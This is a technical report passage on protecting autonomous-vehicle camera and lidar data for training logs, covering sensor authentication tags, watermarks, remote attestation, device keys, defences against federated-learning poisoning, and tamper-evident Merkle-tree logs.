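Hawkes and Wietfeldt suggest setting the level of protection according to how critical the data in each part of the frame are. This is sensible for driving, but less so for a training log. If the stop sign lies in an unprotected part of the frame, an attacker on the cable can paste a yellow square onto it and all the tags will still match. The trigger classifier also selects a clip only after its frames have reached the computer, so the car can't go back and raise their protection.

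An operator who relies on partial protection should therefore record which parts of each frame the tags covered. Otherwise, a reader who sees "all tags valid" can't tell how much of the frame was authenticated.

### What a lidar sends

A lidar measures distance by emitting laser pulses and timing their return, as *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains. If the delay is Δt, the distance is d = cΔt/2, where c is the speed of light. A pulse returns from a stop sign 30 metres away after about 200 nanoseconds, and a one-nanosecond error shifts the measured distance by 15 centimetres.

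The unit also knows the direction of each pulse. With a horizontal angle θ and a vertical angle φ, the point's position is

x = d cos φ cos θ, y = d cos φ sin θ, z = d sin φ

All the points from one sweep form a point cloud. In KITTI, a widely used public driving dataset, each point has three coordinates and a reflection strength, and a sweep has about 120,000 points. At four bytes per value, that is 1.9 megabytes a sweep, or 19 megabytes a second at ten sweeps a second. This is about 5% of the front camera's raw data rate, so protecting all of it takes much less computation.

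*Sensor Data Integrity Verification for Real-time and Resource Constrained Systems* (Changalvala, 2021) distinguishes a simple lidar, which sends the point cloud, from a smart lidar, which recognises objects itself and sends a list of them. A signature from a smart lidar could show that the unit reported a pedestrian, but an engineer couldn't recheck that conclusion without the points. Even in a simple lidar, firmware determines which echoes count as points, so anyone relying on the data also relies on the firmware. The unit can also sign points created by an attacker's laser.

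### MACsec and signed packets

Lidars commonly send their measurements as Ethernet packets, each with the distances and angles for a small slice of the sweep. The receiving software may then convert these to x, y and z coordinates. At 1,500 bytes a packet, a sweep the size of KITTI's needs about 1,300 packets.

MACsec, the IEEE 802.1AE standard, protects Ethernet traffic between neighbouring devices. The devices at each end of a cable share a key, and each packet carries a packet number and an integrity tag, with optional encryption. This increases each packet by at most 32 bytes, or about 2% of the lidar sweep's size overall. MACsec stops someone who taps the cable from changing a packet or resending an old one.

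If there is a network switch between the lidar and the computer, the switch checks the tag, removes it and adds a new one for the next cable. An attacker who controls the switch can therefore change the lidar points before the switch adds the new tag. The MIPI Alliance, which promotes an alternative to MACsec, rightly criticises it for this weakness. Connecting the lidar directly to the computer removes the weakness. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* includes lidars and radars among its image sensors, so a lidar with a CSI-2 connection could use MIPI's end-to-end tags instead.

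A lidar could also sign its packets with a private key, which would let anyone with the public key check them later. Signing every packet would take about 13,000 signatures a second. Signing one hash of each complete sweep would take only ten, but a single lost packet would make the whole sweep impossible to verify. A compromise is to sign one list of packet hashes per sweep. At 32 bytes per hash, the list adds about 42 kilobytes per sweep, and the receiver can check every packet that arrived and see which ones are missing.

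### Hiding the check in the points

Some researchers have tried to avoid tags by hiding a watermark in the point cloud. Changalvala divides space into small cubes, replaces the points in each cube with a single point and moves that point to one of eight positions to encode three bits. A receiver that knows the expected sequence can find the cubes where someone has added or removed points.

Changalvala tested this method on 67 KITTI sweeps, inserting and deleting cars. It raised no false alarms when nothing else disturbed the data. But with 5-centimetre cubes, random noise with a standard deviation of only 3 millimetres made it flag 95% of untampered sweeps. Changalvala reasonably expects little noise on a vehicle's digital network, but lossy compression before upload could cause the same false alarms.

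The watermark can also make the data worse for training. In a test on 25 sweeps, a car detector scored 96.9% average precision in the overhead view without a watermark and 97.6% with 8-centimetre cubes. The score fell to 89.4% with 10-centimetre cubes and 73.4% with 30-centimetre cubes.

The method in *Securing LiDAR Communication through Watermark-based Tampering Detection* (Marazzi, Longari and colleagues, 2024) moves the points less drastically. It divides space into 10-centimetre slices along each of the three axes, then shifts the points in each slice until their average position lies in the upper half to encode a 1 or the lower half to encode a 0. The bits depend on a secret key and the time, so a replayed sweep has the wrong bits. Empty slices are skipped, so emptying a slice or adding points to an empty one misaligns all the later bits.

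The method detected 98.6% of inserted objects and 64 of 68 removals (94.1%), with no false alarms. Embedding took at most 0.056 seconds, less than the 0.1 seconds between sweeps. Marazzi and colleagues compare the method with an earlier one by Long and colleagues, which was 93% to 98% accurate but had false-alarm rates of 8% to 31%. The earlier method checks only each point's distance from the lidar, so an attacker could move an obstacle from in front of the car to behind it undetected.

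The case for watermarks over MACs seems weak for a fleet log. Marazzi and colleagues prefer watermarks because they add no data and show where the tampering happened, but a 16-byte MAC tag adds less than a thousandth of a percent to a sweep, and one tag per packet would also show which slice of the sweep had changed. An attacker without the key has a negligible chance of guessing a tag, whereas the watermark missed 4 of 68 removals. A tag also leaves the points where the lidar measured them.

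In *Geometry-Preserving Blind Watermarking for Raw 3D Point Clouds*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) aim for a watermark that survives processing, so that an owner can recognise a copied point cloud. One neural network hides 16 bits in the points, and a second network recovered 99.9% of the bits from undamaged outdoor lidar sweeps. When they treated any cloud with at least 13 matching bits as marked, they misidentified 0.92% of unmarked clouds and missed 3.93% of marked ones. They state that the watermark is not cryptographic authentication.

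It could help an operator recognise leaked data, but it would be little help in identifying which car the data came from. If each of the 10,000 cars had its own random 16-bit number and a match allowed up to three wrong bits, any recovered number would match about a hundred cars by chance.

Fingerprinting identifies a sensor by its natural noise, without adding anything to the data. *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (2020) reports 90% to 97% accuracy with this method, but it was tested on ultrasonic level sensors of the type used in industrial plants, and the illustrated test had ten of them. Distinguishing 10,000 lidars would be much harder.

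### Why a valid tag proves nothing to the training team

Since the camera and the car's computer share the key, either could have made a given tag. The computer can attribute a valid tag to the camera if it didn't make the tag itself, but an engineer who later receives the clip can't tell which of the two made it.

Suppose the car's owner has taken control of the computer and pasted the yellow square onto frame F, giving F′. The computer already has K, so it can calculate MAC_K(c ∥ F′), which is identical to the tag the camera would have produced for F′. Sending the session keys to the operator wouldn't help, because the engineer could use them to confirm that the tag matches the frame, but not which key holder made it.

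Keeping a record of the SPDM handshake doesn't solve the problem either. The camera's signature in that record can show that a genuine camera helped set up the session, but it doesn't cover any frames because the camera hadn't sent any yet. The watermark of Marazzi and colleagues has the same limitation as a MAC, since the receiver knows the secret and could embed the watermark itself.

The 2024 review *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* argues that vehicle recording systems need non-repudiation, meaning that whoever produced a record cannot plausibly deny it later. A MAC can't provide this, and Jang notes that MIPI's framework gives outsiders no way to trust the data that leaves the processor.

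The tags are still useful to the training team. They stop an owner who has an HDMI adapter but has not broken into the computer, and using the adapter is a much easier attack than breaking in.

### Checking the tags and signing for the log

In Jang's design, a TEE checks the camera's tags and then signs the finished picture. A TEE or a separate security chip in a car could do the same to produce evidence for a training log. For the 20-second clip, it would check the tags on all 600 frames, confirm that no counter value is missing, mask and compress the video, and sign a hash of the result.

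The signed record should also list what the component checked. Jang's manifest entries include whether the sensor passed authentication, which encryption the link used and the frame counter. For a car, it would be useful to add the camera's identity and which parts of each frame the tags covered. The training team can then verify one signature per clip without needing the session keys.

The signature shows only that this component reported the tags as valid. The engineer therefore has to trust the camera's key and firmware, as well as the code that masks and compresses the video, because that code could change the picture after the check. The engineer also has to trust the hardware to isolate the component from an owner who has taken over the rest of the computer.

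The SPDM handshake has to end inside the trusted component, or in hardware that only the component controls. If the ordinary driving software handles the handshake and keeps a copy of the session key K, an intruder in that software can make tags for false frames, and the trusted component will accept them.

The memory that holds frames between the check and the signature also needs protection. A circuit in the processor may verify the tags at full speed and then write the frames to memory. If the operating system can overwrite that memory before the component signs, the component will sign the replacement frames, which would repeat the Nikon fault.

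MACsec makes it harder for a component to authenticate lidar data itself. The network hardware removes the tag on arrival, so a component that receives the packets afterwards can no longer verify them and must rely on the network port and any switches on the way. The component could do the check itself if the packets were signed or if the tags stayed on the data until it reached the component.

### What suppliers have announced

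*Securing Camera Data* (Neustadter and Kalra, 2026) describes a package from the chip-design company Synopsys that implements MIPI's protection for image data. According to Synopsys, the package supports both tag methods and encryption, runs up to 16 separate security configurations at once, works at the full speed of CSI-2, and can also connect radars and lidars. It consists of design blocks that other companies build into their processors, so it isn't evidence that any particular camera or lidar attaches tags.

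Flaherty's *MIPI Security framework protects image data* lists the image-sensor makers onsemi, Omnivision, Sony and STMicroelectronics among the companies that helped develop the framework, along with Nvidia, Mobileye and Qualcomm. Their involvement does not commit them to building it into any given product, and a carmaker can buy a sensor that supports it but leave the protection switched off.

An operator should ask for each sensor's part number, which tag method it supports and how much of each frame the tag protects in the production car. The operator can test the protection directly by disconnecting the front camera, feeding in a recorded video through an adapter and checking whether the car still saves a clip for upload.

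## Keys, secure boot and attestation of the vehicle computer

A signature made in the car is only as reliable as the computer that makes it. If a component in that computer checks the camera's tags and signs the clip, the training team needs to know that the component ran on one of the fleet's own computers and that nobody had replaced its software. Attestation provides evidence of both because hardware in the car signs a statement identifying the device and the software it is running.

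### Secure boot and measured boot

A vehicle computer typically starts in stages. A small program fixed in the chip loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the operating system's kernel, and the kernel starts the driving software. With secure boot, each stage checks the manufacturer's signature on the next one and stops if the check fails. The Tesla Autopilot board that Kühnapfel and colleagues examined starts this way. The computer also needs a minimum version number that software cannot lower, because an old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

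Secure boot alone gives a distant server nothing to check. The server can't see whether a clip's sender started properly or is a laptop imitating a car. Measured boot produces that evidence. Each stage hashes the next one before starting it and adds the hash m to a protected register P:

P_new = H(P_old ∥ m)

Software can extend the register but not overwrite it, and only a restart clears it. After three stages it holds H(H(H(0 ∥ m₁) ∥ m₂) ∥ m₃). If the car's owner installs a modified kernel, the bootloader adds the kernel's hash, m₂, before the kernel runs. The kernel could then add further values, but to hide the modification it would have to add one that brings the register back to the approved result, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a value with a modern hash function.

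Measured boot doesn't stop the modified kernel from running, so a carmaker would normally want secure boot as well. Neither covers what happens after startup, so an intruder who exploits a flaw in the running driving software leaves the register unchanged.

### The hardware that holds the keys

A hardware security module (HSM) stores keys and uses them on request without releasing them. In a car, it is often a small separate core inside a larger chip. In the operator's data centre, it is a guarded machine holding the key that signs device certificates. An HSM will sign whatever an authorised program submits, including a false clip.

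A trusted platform module (TPM) is a standardised security chip, common in PCs, that holds keys and the boot registers. Its endorsement key identifies the chip, and its attestation keys sign the register values. The TPM does not inspect the software itself. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* that another component has to send it the measurements. If that component sends false hashes, the TPM signs register values derived from them.

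A TEE runs a program as well as guarding keys. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, describe the server version that Google uses. The processor signs a measurement of the protected machine's initial memory, together with some data from the application. Later layers use a scheme called DICE, in which each layer measures the next. In a typical DICE design, each layer also derives a secret for the next one:

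sᵢ₊₁ = F(sᵢ, H(codeᵢ₊₁))

F is a one-way function, and the next layer derives its keys from its secret. Changed code therefore gets different keys, which the manufacturer never certified. This scheme suits small vehicle computers without a TPM.

| Mechanism | What it stores | What it measures | What it signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | The manufacturer's public key or its hash | Nothing for outsiders; it checks each stage's signature | Nothing |
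| Measured boot | A running hash of the software started so far | Each stage, before it starts | Nothing by itself |
| HSM | Private and secret keys | Usually nothing | Whatever an authorised program submits |
| TPM | Endorsement and attestation keys, boot registers | Nothing by itself; boot software supplies the hashes | Register values, with a challenge |
| TEE | The protected program's keys and data | The protected program as it loads | That measurement, with data from the program |

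### One upload, from challenge to decision

Birkholz and colleagues wrote their architecture for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. The architecture defines roles and messages and leaves the exact protocol to others. When car number 4,217 uploads the clip of the stop sign, the car is the attester, the operator's checking service is the verifier, and the server that stores training clips is the relying party, because it relies on the verifier's result.

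The verifier sends the car a nonce N, an unpredictable number that it has not used before. The car's security hardware answers with a signature:

σ = Sign_A(N ∥ P ∥ H(U))

A is the car's private attestation key and P is the boot register. U is the public key of a new pair that the clip-signing component created for its uploads.

Including U prevents an attacker from using a healthy car's attestation with their own key. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) uses a similar method on Android phones. The app puts its new public key into a request to Google's integrity service, and the server accepts the key only if Google's verdict contains the same key and confirms the app and the platform.

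The verifier then follows the attestation key's certificate back to an authority it trusts, confirms that N is the number it sent, and compares P with the reference values it expects from approved software. With four hardware variants and three releases on the road, there might be 12 reference values. If all three checks pass, the server can accept clips signed with the private half of U until the car restarts or the session expires.

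A car has several computers, and a clean attestation result for one is little evidence that the others are clean. Birkholz and colleagues describe a "lead attester" that collects evidence from the other parts of a device and passes it on. The driving computer could do this for the cameras and the gateway that connects the car's networks.

The server applies its own policy to the verifier's result. If a car is running last month's release, the server might accept its clips of ordinary scenes but hold clips of rare scenes for review. Holding clips is also sensible when a check fails, because strict comparison with reference values produces false alarms. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating system updates caused healthy machines to fail checks by Keylime, an open-source attestation system. If a new release reaches the cars before its reference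 values reach the verifier, every updated car fails. Discarding their clips would skew the dataset towards regions that update late.

The verifier can sign its result, and the operator should keep the signed result with the clip. A partner company that receives the clip two years later can then check one signature and doesn't need a list of reference values for software that cars no longer run.

### Software at recording time and at upload time

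The nonce proves only that the car signed its answer after the verifier sent N. The measurements in it may be older. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of values recorded at startup and stored until the device has a connection.

A related problem affects clips recorded before the car attests. Suppose a car records a clip at 9:00 with modified software, the owner reinstalls the approved release at noon, and the car attests at 18:00. The attestation evidence is genuine and fresh, but the operator cannot use it to determine what software was running at 9:00.

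A TPM can restrict a key so that it works only while the boot register holds an approved value, which prevents modified software from using it. If the vehicle computer signs each clip with such a key when the recording ends, the signature ties the clip to the software that produced it but does not prove when the clip was recorded.

For the age of a value, the architecture adds two intervals:

(t_check − t_nonce) + (t_sign − t_record) < limit

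The verifier uses its own clock to measure the first interval, the length of the exchange. The car reports the second, the time between creating the value, such as a clip, and signing the evidence. If the exchange takes two seconds and the clip is nine hours old, the sum is within a 24-hour limit. This works only if the car has a clock that its owner can't adjust, and Birkholz and colleagues note that many trusted execution environments (TEEs) have no trustworthy clock of their own.

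### The life of a device key

As with a camera's signing key, generating the key on the chip is safer than copying one in at the factory. The factory can encrypt the copy in transit, but the key used for that encryption also has to reach the production line safely. Even when the chip generates the key, the public half must reach the certificate authority securely. Otherwise, someone on the production line could substitute their own public key and get it certified.

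*End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) requires an authority to certify each sensor device's key once, before the device may contribute data. For machines with TPMs, Keylime's registrar also confirms that the attestation key belongs to the same chip as the certified endorsement key.

A chip maker's certificate proves that a chip is genuine, but anyone may be able to buy the same model. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that lets only its own laptops onto its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. A fleet operator likewise needs its own list of 10,000 keys, each assigned to a particular car.

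The assignment of a key to a car changes when a workshop replaces the computer. The new computer should arrive with its own key, because a thief could also use any function that exports the old one. The operator then assigns the new key to car 4,217 and revokes the old key. If the old key isn't revoked, anyone who buys the discarded board can keep uploading data as car 4,217. The same risk arises when a car is scrapped and its key stays valid.

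When a car is sold, its computer and attestation key can stay the same. The new owner's consent to upload is a separate matter, and a new upload key would let the operator tell the two owners' clips apart. If the car leaves the fleet, the operator should close its keys.

Revocation ends trust in a key early. *Aegon* (2026), a proposal for recording which web content AI agents use, relies on Google's list of revoked keys for Android phones. Once Google adds a phone's attestation key to the list, new receipts from that phone fail the check, and the phone has to create new keys and register again. A fleet should make registering again harder, because an attacker who still controls the vehicle computer could use a new key to regain trust. The operator might require a workshop inspection first.

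Choosing a cut-off date is harder, because a thief with the private key can sign a clip today and date it last year. The operator can be confident only in clips that reached its own servers, or whose hashes did, before the theft. If nobody knows when the theft happened, every clip signed with that key is in doubt.

### Why each car needs its own key

Using a single key for all 10,000 cars would simplify manufacturing, but anyone who extracts it from one car can impersonate the other 9,999. The operator can't tell which car it came from. Revoking the key would cut off the whole fleet, and leaving it in place would let the forgeries continue.

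If cars shared a signing key, limits on each car's contribution would also fail. Suppose the operator accepts no more than two clips of any rare scene from each car, and an attacker needs 50 poisoned clips. The attacker has to compromise 25 cars if each has its own key, but only one if they share a key, because they can use that key to sign the 50 clips in the names of 25 other cars.

Different keys for each car have the same weakness if any car can calculate them all. A manufacturer might calculate each car's key as Kᵢ = F(K_master, i), where i is the serial number. This is reasonable if K_master stays in an HSM at the factory. But if every car stores a copy of K_master to calculate its own key, an attacker who extracts K_master from one car can calculate the keys of all the others.

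Separate keys don't protect against a software flaw that an attacker can exploit remotely in every car. The attacker could use the flaw to make each car's hardware sign false clips without extracting a key. The operator can still recover with an update, and the keys remain secret.

### Attestation against poisoning in federated learning

In federated learning, devices train on their own data and send back changes to the model, so the raw data never leaves them. The server can't inspect the recordings, so it is even more important to verify what kind of device sent the changes.

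*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) described Google's system for Android phones, which had reached tens of millions of devices. The server typically chose a few hundred phones for each round of training. Google wanted people to take part anonymously, so it used Android's remote attestation instead of a login to keep out fake participants. In a round of 300 phones, an attacker who could simulate 30 would control a tenth of the updates. Attestation forces that attacker to obtain real phones with the genuine app. Bonawitz and colleagues claimed only "some protection" against poisoning through compromised devices. They left open the case of "content farms", where people feed misleading input to phones that nobody has tampered with.

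Later systems also check devices before admitting them. *Project Florida* (2023), a federated learning platform, requires an attestation certificate before a device can join a task and supports Google's and Huawei's attestation services.

Such a check covers different things on different platforms. According to *I-HITL* (2026), Google's Play Integrity reports whether an Android phone has a locked bootloader, an unmodified system and recent security patches, and whether the app matches the version on Google Play. Apple's App Attest shows that a genuine app holds a key in the phone's security hardware but doesn't check the operating system, so a server using it has to assume that the owner hasn't removed Apple's restrictions. An operator buying vehicle computers should ask the supplier whether attestation covers the operating system, since "supports attestation" could mean either.

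In Google's later design, described by Eichner and colleagues, phones check the server instead, before they upload encrypted data. This is mainly to protect their users' privacy. The server has to prove which programs will process the data, and a protected service releases the decryption keys only to those programs. Eichner and colleagues found TEEs too scarce on phones, and the code that runs there has to fit into apps that other companies build. A carmaker that chooses its own computer and writes its own software faces fewer of these obstacles.

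Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, attested the training run itself. Their prototype, Sentinel, adds recording instructions to the training program. A recorder in a TEE logs the program's path through its code and how it uses important variables, such as the model's weights and the training error. The recorder signs this log together with the model update and a fresh challenge from the server. The server rejects the update if the program took an unexpected path or changed a variable improperly.

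Zhang and colleagues tested Sentinel with 100 simulated clients and two small image datasets. In all eight tests of a targeted attack, Sentinel reduced the attack's success rate to zero. FLTrust, the best-performing rival in most of these tests, evaluates updates statistically and let through between 0.1% and 49.5% of the attacks. Sentinel's result is less surprising given that the attacks tampered with the program's path or its variables, which Sentinel records. In one untargeted-attack test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, three rivals were slightly more accurate than Sentinel, contrary to the claim that it was the most accurate method under such attacks.

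On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, the recording lengthened training by 9% to 20% and used less than 1% more memory. The server checked each report in at most about 6 milliseconds. These results suggest that a vehicle computer could handle monitoring a short program, such as the one that masks and signs clips, though monitoring the full driving software would be a much larger job.

Sentinel also locks the training data once the program has loaded it. This prevents later changes but doesn't show where the data came from. Footage of a staged junction would still be accepted, and the content farms of 2019 posed a similar problem.

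### When the owner has the hardware in hand

These checks all assume that the hardware keeps its keys secret and reports its measurements correctly. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may trust devices on its own premises but not devices that other people own. This concern applies to privately owned cars, because their owners have physical access to them overnight.

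*Der Spiegel* reported that researchers from the Technical University of Berlin took over Tesla's Autopilot computer in 2023, and that the attack required physical access to the board and tools that cost about 600 euros.

Server TEEs have also proved vulnerable to people who can touch them. Eichner and colleagues excluded physical attacks from their design partly because such attacks require "a very high degree of sophistication". Three attacks published in 2025 weaken that argument:

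- Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and British universities, used a device costing about 50 dollars and access to a server's memory to read data that Intel's SGX protects and to undermine attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP.
- WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, obtained an SGX attestation key with physical access and equipment costing under 1,000 dollars.
- TEE.fail, from a largely overlapping team, used a similar budget to extract attestation keys from newer Intel servers with DDR5 memory, and it also affected AMD's SEV-SNP.

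Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind fall outside what these products are meant to stop.

Car computers use different chips, so none of the three applies directly to a vehicle, but they show that the price of the equipment an attacker needs is a poor defence. Losing an attestation key is especially harmful, because whoever holds it can use a computer outside the vehicle to sign approved measurements for software that never ran.

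Better hardware can still make extraction slower and less reliable. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish between ordinary separation by an operating system, a restricted environment such as a TEE, and specialised hardware that resists people who open the chip or disturb its power supply. An operator could require the specialised hardware for the attestation key alone, which costs less than protecting the whole computer the same way.

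It makes sense to plan for attackers to compromise some private cars. If each car has its own key and a limit on the clips it can submit, an attacker has to repeat the work on each vehicle. Robotaxis that return to a guarded depot can be trusted more than private cars with the same chip, and the operator can record that difference in trust with each clip.

### Approved software can still do the wrong thing

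Even if the hardware is secure and every measurement is correct, attestation shows the operator only which program handled the clip. The operator has to learn what that program does from another source. Haldar, Chandra and Franz made this argument in *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004), in a passage that Husain and Nguyen quote: "Cryptography is good at certifying entities — it is not suitable for certifying behavior."

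In formal terms, a typical client accepts a program B if

A(B) = valid attestation ∧ m(B) ∈ L

where m(B) is the program's measurement and L is the list of approved measurements. Nothing in this condition describes what B does with the data.

Husain and Nguyen built a testbed to demonstrate the gap. One server program resized a photograph and returned it. A second did the same but also kept data from one training step on a copy of the photograph reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Both programs were on the approved list, and across 27 photographs they passed the same checks and returned byte-identical images. When they removed the second program from the list, the client rejected it, so the checks were working.

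The second program kept about 48 kilobytes per photograph, enough to rebuild the reduced copy almost exactly. It stored gradients, numbers that indicate how the training error changes with each of a neural network's settings. For one neuron in the first layer of their network, the gradient for the weights equals the gradient for the bias multiplied by the input x. Anyone with both can divide:

x = ∇W / ∇b

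This works if ∇b is not zero and the gradient comes from a single picture. Husain and Nguyen chose a network where the recovery is easy, and they don't claim that every network leaks in this way. They ran everything in software containers with a simulated hardware key rather than on Apple's system, so the experiment provides no evidence that Apple keeps or learns from anyone's photographs.

The equivalent in a fleet would be an insider who adds a few lines to the clip-signing program that change the recorded speed whenever a car passes one particular junction. Once the operator approves the release, all 10,000 cars pass attestation and sign false records. Eichner and colleagues publish their source code and build instructions so that outsiders can rebuild the program and confirm that it matches the approved measurement. A carmaker could let an outside auditor do the same without publishing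 anything, but in either case someone still has to read the code and notice the extra lines.

The operator can also spot-check video against the sensor's raw frames. The program in the testbed could hide its misbehaviour because the returned picture was unaffected, but a poisoned clip has to differ from an honest one in the data that reaches training. Spot checks can therefore catch such a clip, provided that the operator repeats the processing with independently written software.

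An operator is more likely to find false clips by sampling the kinds of scene where they are concentrated. If 50 of 100,000 clips are false and the operator checks 1,000 at random, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. If those 50 are all among 500 clips of one rare scene, checking 20 of the 500 at random raises the chance to about 88%.

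## Tamper-evident logs on the vehicle

A clip can sit in the car for hours or days before the car connects to Wi-Fi. Attestation gives the operator evidence of what software the car's computer is running, but someone who takes over the computer on Thursday may still be able to change Monday's recordings. A tamper-evident log lets a server detect such changes when it later checks the log, but it can't prevent them.

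### From a plain file to a hash chain

The simplest log is a folder of video files with a list of their names and times. Anyone who can write to the disk can edit the files and the list.

A hash chain makes each entry depend on all the earlier ones. If Dⱼ is entry number j, holding a frame's hash along with the speed, steering angle and position, the car calculates

Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁ ∥ Dⱼ)

Changing entry 500 changes Y₅₀₀ and every value after it, so an operator who already holds a later value, such as the one from the end of the hour, will notice. But the calculation uses no secret, so if no later value has left the car, an attacker can edit entry 500 and recalculate the rest of the chain. For an hour of frames, this takes a modern processor well under a second.

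Adding a MAC to each link introduces a secret key, but the key has to be in the car. An attacker who takes over the computer can use the key to make new tags for the whole log, including entries from before the break-in.

### Keys that the car destroys

Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed a way around this in 1997. The car replaces its key at regular intervals, using a function that nobody can reverse, and destroys the old one. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, replaced the key after every entry instead. An earlier version of their paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the steps, which in simplified form are

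Zⱼ = MAC_Aⱼ(Yⱼ)

Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

The first key, A₀, is a random number that the car shares with the operator's server. For each entry, the car makes the tag Zⱼ with the current key, calculates the next key, and erases the current one. The server can calculate every key from A₀ and check every tag.

An attacker who breaks in after entry t finds only Aₜ₊₁ and would have to reverse H to get Aₜ. An owner who takes over the computer at noon therefore can't make a valid tag for an altered version of the morning's stop at the junction. If they break in after the car makes a tag but before it replaces the key, that entry is exposed too. The car must actually erase each old key. Flash storage often writes a new value to a different place and leaves the old one behind for a while, so the current key should be kept in working memory or security hardware.

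The scheme can also encrypt each entry with a key derived from Aⱼ and the entry's type. The operator could then give a labelling contractor the keys for video entries but not for position entries, and the contractor still couldn't change anything without being detected.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an attacker who breaks into the machine can write anything in the log from then on. Cryptography also can't prevent the attacker from deleting entries. It can only expose the deletion, and only if the machine eventually contacts the server. They describe the scheme as a trade-off between how often the machine is online and how often its owner expects break-ins.

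The server also has to check every tag, which it can do once it has the whole log. Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* describes an attack on a verifier that follows the hash chain but asks the server to confirm only the last tag. Suppose the car last uploaded at 9:00 and the attacker breaks in at noon. The attacker edits an entry from 10:00, recalculates the chain from there and makes valid tags for everything after noon. The last tag is then correct, although the tags between 10:00 and noon no longer match. Schneier and Kelsey wrote that a correct tag on one chain value authenticates all the entries before it, but this is not true if the attacker made that tag.

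The server holds A₀ and could forge any of these tags, so a partner company that doesn't want to trust the operator needs a digital signature. Signing every frame takes a lot of computation. If the vehicle signs only the end of the hash chain, the partner needs an entry for every later frame in the hour to check one early frame, about 3.5 megabytes even if each entry is only a 32-byte hash.

### One signed root for an hour of frames

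A Merkle tree makes that proof much smaller. The car hashes each frame to make a leaf, hCᵢ = H(Fᵢ), then combines neighbouring hashes in pairs:

parent = H(left ∥ right)

The car hashes the frame hashes in pairs, then repeats this on the results until one hash, the root, remains. One camera at 30 frames a second records 108,000 frames an hour. A tree for that hour needs 17 levels of pairing, since 2¹⁶ is 65,536 and 2¹⁷ is 131,072, and the car leaves the unused places empty. It signs the root once.

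To prove that a frame belongs to the hour, the car sends the frame and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The verifier hashes the frame and combines the result with each neighbour in turn, up to the root. The 17 neighbouring hashes are 32 bytes each, or 544 bytes in total. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) gives a larger example with 80 million events, where a hash chain might need an 800-megabyte proof and the paper's tree needs 3 kilobytes.

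Crosby and Wallach also allow for a logger that is dishonest from the start, whereas Schneier and Kelsey assume it is honest until someone breaks in. Crosby and Wallach's assumption better fits a car whose owner modified it before the first drive. Such a car could send the operator one version of the log and show a crash investigator another, each with a valid root.

The car therefore has to answer two kinds of challenge. A membership proof shows that a frame is in the tree, as above. An incremental proof shows that a newer root extends an older one. If the server has the roots from 9:39 and 9:40, the car sends a few hashes from inside the tree, and the server uses them to calculate both roots. This works only if the first 39 minutes are the same in both versions of the tree. The operator and the investigator also have to compare the roots they received. The tree provides no protection if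 nobody issues these challenges, so Crosby and Wallach require at least one honest auditor.

### Cutting out the 20-second clip

Suppose the clip of the stop sign starts 22 minutes into the hour and consists of frames 40,000 to 40,599, counting from zero. The operator wants these 600 frames without the other 107,400.

The car can send one proof for the whole range of frames rather than a separate proof for each, which would take about 326 kilobytes, most of it repetition. Five hashes summarise everything before the clip and seven summarise everything after it. The server hashes the 600 frames, combines them with those 12 hashes and compares the result with the signed root. The proof is 384 bytes, less than the proof for a single frame, because the server computes the lower branches of the tree from the clip. A 600-frame clip in the worst position would need 27 hashes, or 864 bytes.

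The proof also fixes each frame's position in the hour. If someone removes the 90 frames in which the car is stopped at the line, the remaining frames no longer hash to the root.

The trusted component masks and compresses the video before upload, so the leaves have to be hashes of its output. It can also log hashes of the raw frames for later spot checks. Compressed video stores most frames as changes from their neighbours, so the car can cut a clip only at a frame that is stored in full.

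The car soon has to overwrite most of its video, but it can keep the leaves. One camera's leaves take up 3.5 megabytes an hour, and the car can calculate the rest of the tree from them. The clips it keeps remain verifiable after the surrounding footage is overwritten.

### When the end of the log is missing

In a truncation attack, the attacker deletes only the most recent entries. Suppose someone breaks in at 9:40 and removes everything since 9:35, including the traces of the break-in. The remaining 63,000 entries still have correct links and tags, because none of them depends on later entries. Ma and Tsudik point out that the schemes of Bellare and Yee and of Schneier and Kelsey are both vulnerable to this attack while the log is still in the car.

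They add that a fixed logging rate would expose the gap, but dismiss the idea because most systems log events as they happen. A camera is an exception because it produces 30 frames a second whether or not anything is happening. A car that drove for 40 minutes should therefore have 72,000 entries per camera. The operator still needs another source for how long the car drove.

A counter in security hardware is one way to detect that the end of a log is missing. The counter can only go up, and the car increments it while writing the log, so a log that ends at 2,100 when the counter stands at 2,400 has been cut short. Many of these counters wear out or respond slowly, so incrementing them once a second is more realistic than once a frame.

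Sending regular commitments to a server is simpler and probably more useful. Once a minute, the car could send its current root, the number of entries and a signature, about 100 bytes in all. If the server has a root from 9:39 covering 70,200 entries, a log that stops at 63,000 is incomplete. An attacker can then remove at most the last minute of entries without contradicting the server's records.

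This also makes the disappearing keys less important. Schneier and Kelsey designed them for machines that are rarely online and noted that a constant, fast and reliable connection would make them unnecessary. A modern car often has a connection that is too slow or expensive for its video but adequate for 100 bytes a minute. Replacing the keys then mainly protects what the car records between commitments, for instance while it is in an underground car park or its owner is blocking the signal.

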